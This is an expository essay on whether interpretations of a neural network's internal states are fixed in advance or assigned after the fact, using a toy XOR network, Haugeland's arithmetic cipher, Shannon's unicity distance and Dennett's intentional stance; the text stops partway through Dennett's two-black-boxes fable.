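# Whether interpretations of a neural network's internal states can be fixed in advance or are assigned after the fact

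## What has to be settled before an internal state can be given a meaning

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple calculations. Its developers design a training process that adjusts these calculations until the outputs are good enough. They seldom know what steps the finished network goes through. The field of interpretability tries to work out those steps. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) states the goal of the field's mechanistic branch, which is to describe what a network's components do, well enough to predict the network's behaviour or serve some other practical end.

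Researchers in this field usually report what part of a network means, for example that a neuron stands for curves or that a pattern of activity stands for French text. A network contains only numbers, so someone has to supply the meaning. They may have settled how to do so before looking at the numbers, or they may have chosen a meaning that suited them. The issue is older than the field. The philosopher John Haugeland (1978), in *The nature and plausibility of Cognitivism*, described a psychology whose internal states are "interpreted", meaning that theorists regard them as meaningful, and he held that such a science could still be rigorous and empirical. He and Daniel Dennett both asked what an observer must be able to identify in a machine or a brain before saying that its states mean anything or that it believes anything.

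### A network small enough to read in full

The network below has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. Two neurons, h1 and h2, sit between the inputs and the output, and each computes one number. The network was not trained, and its rules fit on three lines.

- h1 = 1 if x1 + x2 is at least 1, and otherwise 0
- h2 = 1 if x1 + x2 is 2, and otherwise 0
- output = 1 if h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, and otherwise 0

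| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With both inputs at 0, neither neuron turns on and the output is 0. When only one input is 1, the sum is 1, which turns on h1 but not h2, so the output is 1. When both inputs are 1, both neurons turn on, and h2 keeps the output at 0. The network therefore computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A staircase lamp with a switch on each floor works this way.

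The staircase-wiring task defines x1 and x2 in advance as switches and the output as the lamp, but it doesn't define h1 or h2. The reader of the table supplies their natural names, "at least one" and "both", and other names fit the table just as well. On these four inputs, h1 is also the larger of x1 and x2, and h2 is their product. The two neurons can also share a single description, since h1 + h2 is the number of switches that are on.

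The task also doesn't determine the meaning of a network's internal states indirectly, because there is more than one way to do it. A second network could have one neuron that is active when only the first switch is on and another that is active when only the second is on, and turn the lamp on when either neuron is active. Its outputs would match the first network's for every input, but "both" would be the wrong name for anything inside it.

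### The basic vocabulary

An *activation* is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of a network takes on for a given input. For the input (0, 1), the activation of the middle layer above is (1, 0).

A *unit* is whatever part of the internal state an interpreter gives a meaning to. It may be a neuron, a group of neurons, or a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted sum of neurons. The difference h1 − h2 is a direction, with weights 1 and −1, and it equals 1 exactly when one switch is on. Interpreters consider groups and directions because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated properties. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) summarises one hypothesis that networks use directions almost at right angles to one another, which lets them represent more properties than they have neurons.

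A *feature* is a unit that researchers take to stand for one property of the input or of the computation, and a *label* is the words used to describe that property. Researchers also use "feature" for the property itself, so the word can refer to a direction inside a model or to the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the unit the vehicle and the property the content, and Williams and colleagues recommend that interpretability researchers make the same distinction. Here, "feature" means the vehicle.

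A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a named property from a network's activations. A probe for "the two switches agree" would succeed on the network above, because 1 − h1 + h2 always gives the answer. A probe for "the first switch is on" could not succeed, because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical activations in the middle layer. A probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it.

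A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned list. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it passes a list of N numbers through a layer of more than N numbers, under a constraint that keeps most of them at zero, and then rebuilds the original list from that wider layer. Researchers then treat the wider layer as a dictionary of concepts.

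The demand for few active entries affects which things are given a meaning, as the staircase network shows. If each neuron has its own entry, the activation (1, 1) needs two active entries. A dictionary with one entry for the pattern (1, 0) and another for (1, 1) needs only one active entry at a time. The (1, 0) entry is active when exactly one switch is on, so the preference for sparseness has replaced "at least one" with "exactly one" among the things to be named.

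In an *intervention*, researchers deliberately change an internal state to see how the output changes. Setting h2 to 0 while both switches are on turns the lamp on, which is evidence that h2 was keeping it off. Researchers test for causal alignment, a correspondence between the steps of a proposed algorithm and parts of the network, by making matching changes in both.

A *held-out test* checks an interpretation on cases that nobody used to choose it. The table already covers every ordinary input to the staircase network, but the network can also be given 0.6 and 0.6. The sum is then 1.2 and h1 turns on, although neither input is 1. The label "the inputs add up to at least 1" still fits h1, but "at least one input is 1" and "the larger of the two inputs" do not.

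### Four things to fix, and three times to fix them

An interpreter has to settle what counts as an input, an output, and an internal unit, and what scheme to use for assigning meanings to the units.

Inputs and outputs are easy to settle for the staircase, but harder where the same hardware can serve several purposes. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, describe a vending machine whose coin detector goes into the same physical state for a US quarter and a Panamanian quarter-balboa. Which coin the state means depends on what people use the machine for. A language model's output also has to be specified, since it may be the finished text, the next word, or the probability of every possible next word. An intervention can shift the probabilities without changing the text, so an interpreter who has not specified the output can report the intervention as either a success or a failure.

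Researchers disagree more about which units to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", and they reject the obvious division into neurons, layers and other architectural parts. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention for a given purpose, as biologists study cells for some purposes and organs for others. If they are right, the timing of the choice matters more, because nothing in the network would eventually lead every interpreter to the same units.

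The fourth item is the *interpretation scheme*, a rule that assigns a meaning to every state or symbol of a given kind, not just to one occurrence. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, asked for a regular specification of what all of a system's symbols mean. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, starts from a minimal version, on which a state carries information if a mapping or interpretation function assigns it a content. She adds that in an account of the mind, the assigned content must also play some part in the explanation.

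A scheme commits its author to more than a set of labels does. The labels "at least one" and "both" don't determine what any other neuron means. Suppose instead the rule is that a neuron which turns on when the sum of its inputs reaches k means "at least k switches are on". This rule gives the same two labels, and it also determines in advance what to call the third neuron in a building with three switches.

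Each of the four can be fixed at one of three times.

- *Before training.* The designers decide what a unit is to stand for and train the network to use it that way.
- *After training, but before anyone examines the activations.* The researchers draw up a set of concepts that the network might use and then look for components that correspond to them. Sharkey and colleagues call this concept-based interpretability.
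- *After examining the activations.* The researchers take the network apart first and then work out what the parts do, which the same review calls reverse engineering.

A single study can mix these times. Inputs and outputs are nearly always settled before training. In a typical probe study, the researcher names the property before looking at the activations, then finds the direction that carries it by fitting a probe to them, so the label comes before the unit. With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher chooses the dictionary size and how strongly to encourage sparsity beforehand. The units emerge from the activations, and the labels usually come later still, when someone looks at what makes each unit active. Fitting by computer counts as examination here because a procedure that selects one direction out of many uses the data, just as a person reading through examples does.

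### A rule that can fail, and a rule chosen first

The demand that an interpretation be fixed in advance conflates two requirements. The logical requirement is that one can state the scheme as a general rule that can fail on new cases. The procedural requirement is that someone chose the scheme before seeing the data it is meant to explain.

Lee and colleagues defend the logical requirement, which they call falsifiability, meaning that targeted tests or interventions could in principle prove a claim wrong. They imagine a translation model in whose training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One neuron determines whether the Spanish translation takes the masculine form. "Doctor" and "male" fit the neuron equally well on those data, but only "doctor" suggests that the model infers sex from profession. Each label is a falsifiable general claim, because it rules out something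 that the other allows.

A cipher shows how a scheme can meet the logical requirement but not the procedural one. The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems*, a page of course material, presents a system that manipulates fourteen letters by fixed rules. Given the string "aka", it appends "ce". If a is 7, k is a plus sign, c is 1 and e is 4, the line reads 7 + 7 followed by 14, which is a correct sum. There are over 87 billion ways to pair the fourteen letters with ten digits and four arithmetic signs, and an observer finds the right key by studying the output. That key is still a general rule, since it gives each letter the same meaning wherever it occurs, and the next line could be false under it. But the observer chose the key because it made the known lines true, so the interpretation of those lines was assigned after the fact.

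How much this matters depends on how many other keys would have fit equally well. Going by that line alone, "aka" followed by "ce" could also be 8 + 8 and 16, or 9 × 9 and 81. Nine readings of the four letters make the line true, and each leaves the other ten letters free, so more than 32 million complete keys fit. Agreement with the line is therefore very weak evidence for any one of them. A second line that brings in new letters rules out most of these keys, and a key that keeps producing true sums on further lines is well supported, no matter how late the observer found it.

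An interpretation can also be fixed in advance but be too vague to test well. For example, a researcher could write down before training starts that a certain neuron will have "something to do with tone", but hardly any activation could count against that claim.

Setting the rule and the pass mark before the analysis is useful when either could otherwise be adjusted to fit the result. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a sceptical reader who is told a component has a certain role cannot tell whether the researcher has identified a mechanism or fitted a story to noise. It proposes that the researcher set a numerical threshold before the analysis, so that a claim that misses it counts as failed and cannot be replaced with a weaker one. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of how researchers grade labels, follows this practice. For one test, the rule written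 beforehand required two sets to disagree about the best explanation by at least 0.25, with a p-value below 0.05, and the record marks later analyses as post hoc. Such a record helps protect the verdict from adjustment, but it does not show that the units were well chosen or that the threshold was sensible.

A held-out test lets a scheme chosen after the fact recover part of what it lost. Once the observer writes the cipher key down and stops changing it, the key is fixed in advance for every line the system has yet to produce. But the test can't decide between two interpretations unless the new cases distinguish them. If the held-out sentences for the translation model come from the same source as the training data, every doctor in them is again a man and every man a doctor, so "doctor" and "male" will both pass. A sentence about a female doctor, or about a man in some other job, would separate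 them.

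## A machine whose output has to be deciphered: Haugeland's account

In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland worked through a longer cipher than the Open University's. He imagined someone finding a machine that prints strings of digits, the four signs of arithmetic and the equals sign, such as 71÷92× and =61=040. The strings make no sense if the marks have their usual meanings, and he called the result "arithmetic salad".

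The usual meanings are only one scheme, though. The machine manipulates shapes according to rules, and the shape 7 could just as well stand for nine. Haugeland tried two other schemes, each of which assigns the same fifteen meanings to the same fifteen marks in a different order.

| Printed mark | First scheme | Second scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | equals | equals |
| 2 | plus | divided by |
| 3 | minus | times |
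| 4 | times | minus |
| 5 | divided by | plus |
| 6 | zero | zero |
| 7 | one | nine |
| 8 | two | eight |
| 9 | three | seven |
| 0 | four | six |
| + | five | five |
| − | six | four |
| × | seven | three |
| ÷ | eight | two |
| = | nine | one |

The second scheme replaces each mark in 71÷92× with another. The 7 becomes 9, the 1 becomes =, the ÷ becomes 2, the 9 becomes 7, the 2 becomes ÷, and the × becomes 3, so the string reads 9 = 27 ÷ 3. The machine's six strings come out as follows.

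| Printed string | First scheme | Second scheme |
|---|---|---|
| =5=1÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 71÷92× | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| =÷3−1−8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| =61=040 | 90 = 94 × 4 | 10 = 16 − 6 |
| +1−5940 | 5 = 6 ÷ 3 × 4 | 5 = 4 + 7 − 6 |
| 84−1×5= | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

The first scheme gives every string the form of an equation, which looks like progress, but all six equations are false. Some are far off, such as 94 × 4 = 90, where the correct product is 376. Under the second scheme, all six equations are true.

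### How many schemes make the strings true

There are about 1.3 trillion ways to assign fifteen meanings to fifteen marks, one to each. Haugeland put the number at over a trillion and called a scheme that makes the output true "a rare and special discovery". The six strings are short enough that we can calculate how rare it is, assuming that each is an ordinary equation with one equals sign and that no number starts with a zero or a minus sign.

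Only the mark 1 appears in all six strings, so it has to be the equals sign. Any mark at the end of a string, or beside the equals sign, has to be a digit, because an operation needs a number on both sides. This identifies nine marks as digits: =, ÷, 7, ×, −, 8, 6, 0 and +. The five left over (2, 3, 4, 5 and 9) must be the four operations and one more digit. In +1−5940 the marks 5, 9 and 4 are in a row, and two operations cannot be next to each other, so 9 is the digit.

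Next, in =61=040, the operation 4 combines a two-digit number with its own last digit, and the result is another two-digit number with the same first digit. Multiplication or division would either change the number too much or leave it unchanged, so 4 means plus or minus. Checking the remaining combinations leaves exactly two schemes. One is Haugeland's, and the other swaps the meanings of 0 and +, so that 0 stands for five and + for six. Those marks occur in only two of the strings, which then read 10 = 15 − 5 and 6 = 4 + 7 − 5 and are both still true.

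Six true equations eliminate all but two of the schemes, and a further string can decide between those two. Haugeland supposed that the machine prints 7401 and asked how the line will end. Nobody could guess from the shapes alone. His first scheme translates the string as 1 × 4 =, but its translations have been false every time, so the interpreter has no reason to expect a four. His second scheme gives 9 − 6 =, and since its translations have all been true, the interpreter should expect the mark for three, which is ×. The rival scheme gives 9 − 5 =, so an interpreter using it should expect the mark for four, which is −. If the machine prints ×, the second scheme is the only one of the 1.3 trillion left.

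This is a held-out test, because the interpreter settles on the scheme before the last mark appears. Strictly, the scheme predicts only a value, not the marks used to express it. One of the six strings has a sum on its right-hand side, so the scheme would also pass if the machine finished the line with the marks for 2 + 1. The machine is also imaginary, so × is the right ending only because Haugeland built the example that way.

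### Why prefer the true reading

Haugeland gave three reasons for preferring the second scheme. First, the marks do not favour any scheme, so an interpreter needs something to distinguish the one they adopt, and few schemes turn the output into truths. Second, a scheme that does so connects the machine to numbers closely enough that someone who trusts the machine can learn arithmetic from it, and someone who knows arithmetic can predict what it will print, as with 7401. Third, and most important to him, interpreting something means making sense of it. A stream of random falsehoods makes no more sense than the raw marks, so a scheme that produces one is not an interpretation. He allowed that a machine whose output is mostly true can occasionally print something meaningful but false.

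These reasons do not always pick out the same scheme. Suppose an interpreter keeps the second scheme but reads the mark 1 as "does not equal". Every string is now false, as in 1 + 1 ≠ 2. Yet this scheme is as rare as the original and supports the same predictions, because an interpreter who expects a falsehood after 9 − 6 ≠ will also expect a three. Only the demand for sense counts against it, and these falsehoods are regular, unlike the random ones Haugeland compared to gibberish. To reject the scheme, the interpreter has to assume that a machine worth interpreting mostly prints truths. This assumption, which philosophers call a principle of charity, is reasonable, but it comes from the interpreter rather than the machine.

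The prediction about 7401 also depends on the machine continuing as it began. Haugeland could explain why it would in the case of logic and mathematics. A rule is truth-preserving if applying it to true strings only ever adds more true strings. If a machine starts from strings that are true under some scheme, and all its rules are truth-preserving under that scheme, then everything it prints will be true under the scheme, even though the machine handles only shapes. Haugeland called such a machine a semantic engine, a term he took from Dennett. An interpreter who can inspect the machine's rules can therefore prove that all its future output will be true, which no finite number of printed lines could establish.

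### Fixing the marks before fixing their meanings

Haugeland's finder chooses an interpretation scheme after seeing the output, but can tell which marks are the same and which are different before choosing one. Otherwise there would be no list of fifteen distinct marks to assign meanings to.

In a scanned copy of the essay, the schemes fail through no fault of their own, because the scanning software divided the ink into the wrong units. It read the division sign in the first string as a plus sign followed by a hyphen, so under the second scheme that string becomes 1 + 1 = 54, which is false, instead of 1 + 1 = 2. Elsewhere the software read the figure 1 as a capital I, a sixteenth mark to which neither scheme assigns a meaning.

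Haugeland built this requirement into his definition of a formal system, which is a game played with tokens according to rules. A token is an individual piece, such as one pawn, and a type is a kind of piece, such as pawns in general. Two tokens belong to the same type if the rules treat them alike. In an ornamental chess set, every pawn may be a different figurine, but they are all pawns because they move as pawns do. Haugeland required each token's type to be definite, with no borderline cases. In his poker example, players can bet exactly 613 units with chips but not with tablespoons of coloured sand, because a 2 per cent measuring error makes the uncertainty in the six hundreds about four times as large as the three single units. Nobody could tell whether the bet was 613 or 610, so a scheme that gave those two numbers different meanings could not be applied.

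The finder of the arithmetic machine sees only its printed output, not the rules that determine which shapes belong to the same type, and so has to assume that each shape is one type. If the rules treated a slanted 7 differently from an upright one, the finder would count fifteen types where the machine had sixteen.

A physical device also has more than one set of tokens. A computer running a program works on bits at one level, on the instructions of a programming language at another, and perhaps on chess pieces at a third. Haugeland held that there is no single right answer as to which machine it really is. An interpreter therefore has to choose a level before looking for meanings, because a scheme for interpreting the chess pieces can't be used to interpret the bits.

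This choice is harder with neural networks. Their developers usually define the input and output tokens, but a neuron's activation can take any of a great many values, so someone has to decide how high it must be to count as "active". In Haugeland's example, the tokens are identified before anyone tries to interpret them.

### When truth is not the test

Arithmetic is a special case, because only truth matters and anyone can check it. Questions, commands and jokes are neither true nor false, so Haugeland gave a more general criterion that covers them. On his account, to interpret a system is to find meanings for its outputs under which they "consistently make reasonable sense", given its earlier inputs and its other outputs. The arithmetic machine has no inputs, so its six strings had to make sense in light of one another.

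He then listed what making sense involves. The system should draw obvious conclusions from what it already holds and tend to get rid of contradictions. Its reports should fit its surroundings. If a certain token appears whenever a rabbit runs past, an interpreter who takes it to mean a flaming giraffe probably has the wrong scheme. Its replies in conversation should be relevant. A system asked for the capital of Illinois could sensibly answer "Springfield" or "I don't know". "Chicago" is wrong, but it makes more sense than a true but irrelevant statement about sums. The system's promises and commands should also suit the circumstances, so it should not give orders without the authority to do so.

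The rabbit example adds a type of evidence that was missing from the arithmetic example. An interpreter of printed strings can only compare them with each other and with a subject they might be about. When a system has sensors, the interpreter can also see what was in front of the system when a token appeared, and can put something else there.

Haugeland admitted that he knew of no satisfactory account of what making sense is, and he doubted that a precise definition was possible. He called this one of the deepest problems facing cognitive science. The lack of such an account is a serious weakness if the aim is to say beforehand what would count against a scheme. With 7401 the interpreter can name the mark that would refute the reading, but two judges of a conversation may disagree about whether an odd reply is a failure of the scheme, a mistake by the system or a dry joke. A judge who likes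 the scheme can choose the more generous explanation. The "Chicago" example shows that making sense is a matter of degree, so someone has to set a threshold, which the criterion does not supply. The criterion does exclude schemes that turn nearly everything into nonsense, but it gives little help in choosing between two schemes that both produce fairly sensible conversation.

### What the output leaves open about the inside

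As with the staircase lamp, a scheme for interpreting the outputs gives no meaning to anything inside the machine. The machine might have a part that adds, or it might store a long list of true equations and print them one by one. In *Comments on John Haugeland's "The Nature and Plausibility of Cognitivism"* (1978), the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy made this distinction for theories of the mind. In one kind of theory, a person's outputs relate to the inputs as a conclusion relates to its premises. In a stronger kind, the mechanism between them is also a process of deduction. McCarthy accepted the first kind for many more mental phenomena than the second, because a skilled action can be reasonable even if no chain of reasoning produced it.

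The 1978 Haugeland paper that McCarthy discussed used the term "intentional black box" for a system that an observer interprets from the outside. In *Computationalism* (1990), the philosopher Eric Dietrich drew on that paper and a 1983 book by Robert Cummins to describe the role of such interpretation in explanation. To explain a system's behaviour as computing a function, a theorist must be able to interpret its initial state as the function's input and its final state as the output. If no one can identify these states and interpret them this way, the system does not count as computing the function.

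On this account, the theorist interprets the internal states later, by breaking the function into a sequence of smaller ones. Each state in between has to serve as the output of one step and the input of the next. If a machine computes (2 + 3) × 4 by adding first, some state after that step has to be readable as 5. Dietrich also required the theorist to understand the smaller functions beforehand, so the set of available operations, such as adding and multiplying, is fixed in advance even though the meanings of particular internal states emerge from the analysis.

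The two machines in his main example, like the two staircase networks, have the same outputs but different insides. Both take two numbers and return their product. Given 4 and 7, the first adds up four sevens, while the second looks up the answer in a stored table. Dietrich held that only the first is a multiplier, since somebody had to do the multiplying before the table could exist. An observer who could not open the machines, and who found no difference in their speed or heat output, would reasonably call both of them multipliers, but opening them would change the answer.

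A machine's outputs do not settle which function it computes, because infinitely many functions fit any finite record of inputs and outputs. A machine that has multiplied correctly a million times might be designed to give some other answer next. Dietrich replied that theorists are justified in settling on one function once they find an understandable procedure that explains how the system computes it. He accepted that this makes the explanation relative to what theorists understand and find satisfactory, but said the same is true of all explanations. Looking inside the machine does add evidence that more outputs might never supply. But finding a procedure that theorists understand is an easier test to pass than predicting the next mark, and it favours mechanisms that resemble ones people already know.

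### How much output fixes a scheme

Ciphers can be used to measure how quickly more output rules out alternative interpretations. In *Small Intentional Systems*, McCarthy (1979) asked whether *Uncle Tom's Cabin* could really be a chemistry book in some other language. He thought experience with cryptograms refuted some philosophers' argument that it could, because what a book says is entirely relative to a language.

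In a simple substitution cipher, the writer replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, always the same one. According to McCarthy, thirty or forty letters are typically enough to recover the original, and solvers never arrive at a completely different text. The worst case he knew was a French cryptogram with two solutions that differ by one letter. The prisoner has said nothing in both, but he is dead (*mort*) in one and strong (*fort*) in the other. McCarthy also looked for strings that spell a word in both English and Russian, and knew of none longer than three letters. One three-letter example is POT, which a Russian reader pronounces "rot" and takes to mean a company of soldiers.

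The French sentence, which has thirty letters, is ambiguous for the same reason as Haugeland's six strings. The letter in question occurs only once, and no other word depends on it. In the arithmetic strings, 0 and + occur in only two lines, and in both the swap cancels out. Ambiguity therefore depends on both the total amount of text and how often each symbol occurs where a wrong reading would show.

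Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, showed how to estimate how much text is enough to determine the key. His estimate, called the unicity distance, is the uncertainty about the key divided by the uncertainty that each letter of text removes. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. There are 26! ways to rearrange the alphabet (26 × 25 × 24, down to 1), and picking out one of them takes about 88 bits.

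English text reduces this number because most strings of letters are not English. A letter chosen at random from 26 would carry 4.7 bits. In English, a reader can often guess the next letter, so each letter carries only about 1.5 bits by one common estimate. The difference, about 3.2 bits a letter, is the redundancy. A wrong key usually turns the ciphertext into something that isn't English, so each additional letter divides the number of surviving keys by about 2 to the power 3.2, or roughly nine.

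unicity distance = uncertainty about the key ÷ redundancy per letter = 88 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

By this estimate, 20 letters would leave some 22 million keys that still produce readable English, and 28 would leave about one. The result depends on the assumed redundancy of English. McCarthy cited Shannon for a limit of one bit of information per English word, but Shannon's estimate was roughly one bit per *letter*. At one bit per letter instead of 1.5, the distance falls to 24 letters. The estimate also ignores letters that never occur in the text. A short text can have only one reading even when part of the key remains undetermined. The French sentence, for example, uses only twelve different letters, so a solver can read it without learning how the key treats the other fourteen.

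The arithmetic machine has 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, possible schemes. Picking out one takes about 40 bits, less than half as many as for the alphabet. The six strings, which contain 39 marks, narrow the schemes to two and so supply 39 of the 40 bits. The line beginning 7401 supplies the last one. The first string alone would fit many schemes, as a single line of the Open University's cipher did.

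These calculations assume a fixed alphabet, so that everyone agrees which marks are the same. They also assume that the solver knows the target language and can tell English from gibberish, or a true sum from a false one. If a machine printed true statements about an unfamiliar subject, its output would look random even under the right key. Interpreters of neural networks often face a version of this problem, since a network may track properties of its input for which people have no word.

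The key also has to be simple. The calculation for English works because the key stays at 88 bits however long the text becomes, so a long enough text supplies more than 88 bits of redundancy. Suppose instead that the writer shifts every letter by its own random amount. Each letter then adds 4.7 bits to the key but supplies only 3.2 bits of redundancy, so the shortfall grows with the text. Any English sentence of the right length is then a possible solution. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* could be deciphered as a chemistry book with such a key, but the key would have to be about as long as the book and would contain all the chemistry.

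McCarthy made a related point using Gregory Chaitin's measure of complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. He argued that the shortest program for a whole book would contain knowledge of the subject and generate the text from it, and the longer the book, the more space that knowledge would save. This is a reason to prefer the interpretation with the short key, even when a contrived one fits every letter. It also shows why an interpretation scheme has to give a symbol the same meaning wherever it occurs. If an interpreter can choose a new meaning at each occurrence, or add an exception to a neuron's label whenever an example doesn't fit, the key grows with the data and no amount of data can prove the interpreter wrong.

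## A chess-playing computer and the reading of brain states: Dennett's account

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) uses the example of someone playing chess against a computer to explain how an observer can ascribe beliefs and desires to a machine, an animal or a person without knowing anything about its insides. Unlike Haugeland's finder, who had to work out what each printed mark meant, the player can already read the computer's printout as moves and only wants to know which move comes next.

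### Three ways to predict a move

The opponent could try to use the physical state of the computer's circuits and the laws of nature to predict what the computer will print. Dennett called this the *physical stance*. It would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it. People mostly reserve this stance for breakdowns, such as when a machine does nothing because it isn't plugged in.

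From the *design stance*, the opponent predicts the computer's moves by working through the program's instructions, ignoring the materials and assuming that every part does its job. A typist who expects a bell as the carriage nears the margin takes the same stance towards a typewriter. These predictions fail if a part breaks.

By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. The opponent's best hope was to take the *intentional stance*, which means working out the most rational move for a player with the computer's goals and information, and predicting that the computer will make it. This also assumes that the program is well designed, so the prediction can fail when the program plays badly, even if every part works.

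Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He left aside whether a chess-playing computer really has beliefs, because calling those beliefs an "information store" would not change the calculation people use to predict its behaviour. He also treated the choice of stance as practical. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

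### What the opponent has to know first

To find the computer's most rational move, the opponent has to know its goals (checkmate, and winning pieces on the way), the rules that limit it, and the information it has. That information includes where the pieces stand and may include the opponent's own weaknesses.

All of these are descriptions in the vocabulary of chess. The computer's physical output is type striking paper, and the opponent has to treat it as a bishop taking a rook before asking whether it is a good move. Dennett showed that the choice of description can change what we predict, using an example aimed at the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted laws linking physical stimuli to bodily motions. Suppose a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food, and the experimenter moves the bar an inch farther away. A law about motions implies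 that the mouse will take four steps and jab at the air. Most people would expect a fifth step, because they take the output to be pressing the bar.

For a chess-playing computer, the rules of chess and the machine's purpose supply the right descriptions, but an observer of unfamiliar creatures on another planet would have to find them. Dennett suggested starting with what endangers and sustains the creatures, then working out which goals, information and actions would help them survive. His "only points of anchorage" were the creatures' needs for survival, the regularities in their behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection had designed them well, none of which is an internal state. The observer can later revise the account of the creatures' needs and surroundings.

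### How rationality fixes the ascription

Suppose the opponent leaves a rook where the computer's bishop can safely take it. If the computer is trying to win and has registered the position, it should take the rook. If it does something else, the opponent can conclude that it missed the rook, that it was pursuing something better, such as a forced checkmate, or that the program is poor. Dennett observed that people usually revise the information or goals they attribute to the computer before they doubt its rationality. An interpreter can therefore explain away almost any single surprise, but the interpretation is constrained because the same beliefs and goals must also predict the moves that follow.

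Beliefs and desires also depend on each other. A man who stands under a tree shows that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and shows that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. In an extreme case, a chess computer that wants to lose, but believes that a player loses by checkmating the other side, would play exactly like one that wants to win and knows the rules, so no one could tell the two apart from any number of games. This is the same kind of reinterpretation as reading Haugeland's equals sign as "does not equal".

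Natural selection can't rule out the inverted reading, because it acts on behaviour, and the behaviour is the same under both readings. Dennett's stronger claim does rule it out, because he held that the concept of belief applies only where most of a system's beliefs are true, and that nobody can coherently describe a system for producing false beliefs. The interpreter therefore has to choose the reading on which the computer's beliefs about the rules are true. This condition, like Haugeland's demand for sense, comes from the interpreter rather than the machine.

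Skinner suspected that talk of beliefs could fit any data. Dennett replied with a prediction that could fail. He said that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. But the prediction would hold equally well for Martians who could talk with us, because it depends on their competence, not on how they calculate. Dennett concluded that the success of such predictions neither confirms nor disconfirms any account of how a system is designed. For example, an opponent could predict a chess computer's every move without learning anything about which circuits store the bishop's position.

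### Labels for parts of a machine

Dennett wanted to know what goes on inside a system. He thought a theorist who calls an internal event a "message" takes out a "loan of intelligence", because a message needs something that can read it. The theorist repays the loan by finding a mechanism that reads the message without needing an intelligent reader of its own.

In his 1978 essay collection *Brainstorms*, Dennett asked when it is justified to give a program's parts and states mental labels such as "belief". His example was a face-recognition program in which a feature detector sends its output to a decision unit, which searches a memory for similar faces. A programmer can call any state of the program "the belief that I have seen this face" and then predict exactly what the program will do in that state. But the precision comes from the program's specification, so any other label would allow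 the same prediction. For Dennett, a label is apt when the part is designed well enough to do the job the label describes.

We can correctly ascribe many beliefs to a system without any part of it corresponding to each one. A system that believes 100 is less than 101 presumably also believes that 100 is less than 102, and so on without end, so it can't have a separate state for each belief. Similarly, when a programmer says that a program "assumes that faces are symmetrical", the program doesn't have to perform an act of assuming. Dennett compared looking for a physical state behind every belief to seeing the plaque at Greenwich and then looking for a trail of molecules along every line of longitude. If he is right, failing to find a feature for a belief does not show that the system lacks that belief.

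### Reading a brain like a page

Dennett (1975), in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, considered the possibility that some beliefs are stored in the brain as sentences, in a code that investigators could one day crack. For this to work, the code would need a grammar and a finite vocabulary, so that investigators who had learned it could read new sentences and use them to check their readings. Different sentences would have to differ physically in ways that a feasible test could detect. The stored sentences would also have to match what the person believes by ordinary standards.

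The requirements about grammar and physical differences resemble Haugeland's demand that an interpreter be able to tell the marks apart before giving them meanings. The matching requirement is different, because investigators can check it only against what the person says and does.

One obstacle is that people have endlessly many arithmetical beliefs. The brain would have to store a core of sentences and derive the rest when needed, and the mechanism that derives them could not itself consist only of more sentences. Another obstacle is that a sentence in the right place need not be a belief. Dennett imagined surgeons writing into a man's brain that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. When asked whether he has any siblings, the man mentions the brother. When asked for the brother's name, he may realise that he has no brother, which means the rest of his mind has overridden the sentence.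 If he instead keeps insisting that he has a brother, untroubled that he knows nothing else about him, he is too irrational on the subject for the word "belief" to fit.

Dennett had already made the general point in his 1971 essay, which imagines a theory of someone's neurology that lets investigators read off every proposition the person will agree to. He argues that they may have found the person's beliefs or merely a set of "assent-inducers", depending on how consistent, reasonable and true the propositions are.

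### Two black boxes

So far, meanings have helped an observer predict. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett told a fable in which scientists can already predict everything that happens but still need meanings to explain it.

A wire joins two black boxes. One has two buttons, alpha and beta, and the other has a red, a green and an amber light. Alpha always turns on the red light and beta always turns on the green one. Each press sends a string of ten thousand bits along the wire, and scientists studying the boxes can find nothing that the alpha strings have in common. They open the boxes and trace every step until they can calculate which light any string will turn on, but they still can't say why every alpha string turns on the red light.

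The builders know that each box contains a computer with a large store of facts about the world, and that the two computers use different codes. Alpha makes the first computer send a sentence that is true according to its store, and beta makes it send a false one. The second computer translates the sentence and checks it against its own store. It then turns on the red light if the sentence is true, the green light if it is false, and the amber light if it can't interpret the sentence.

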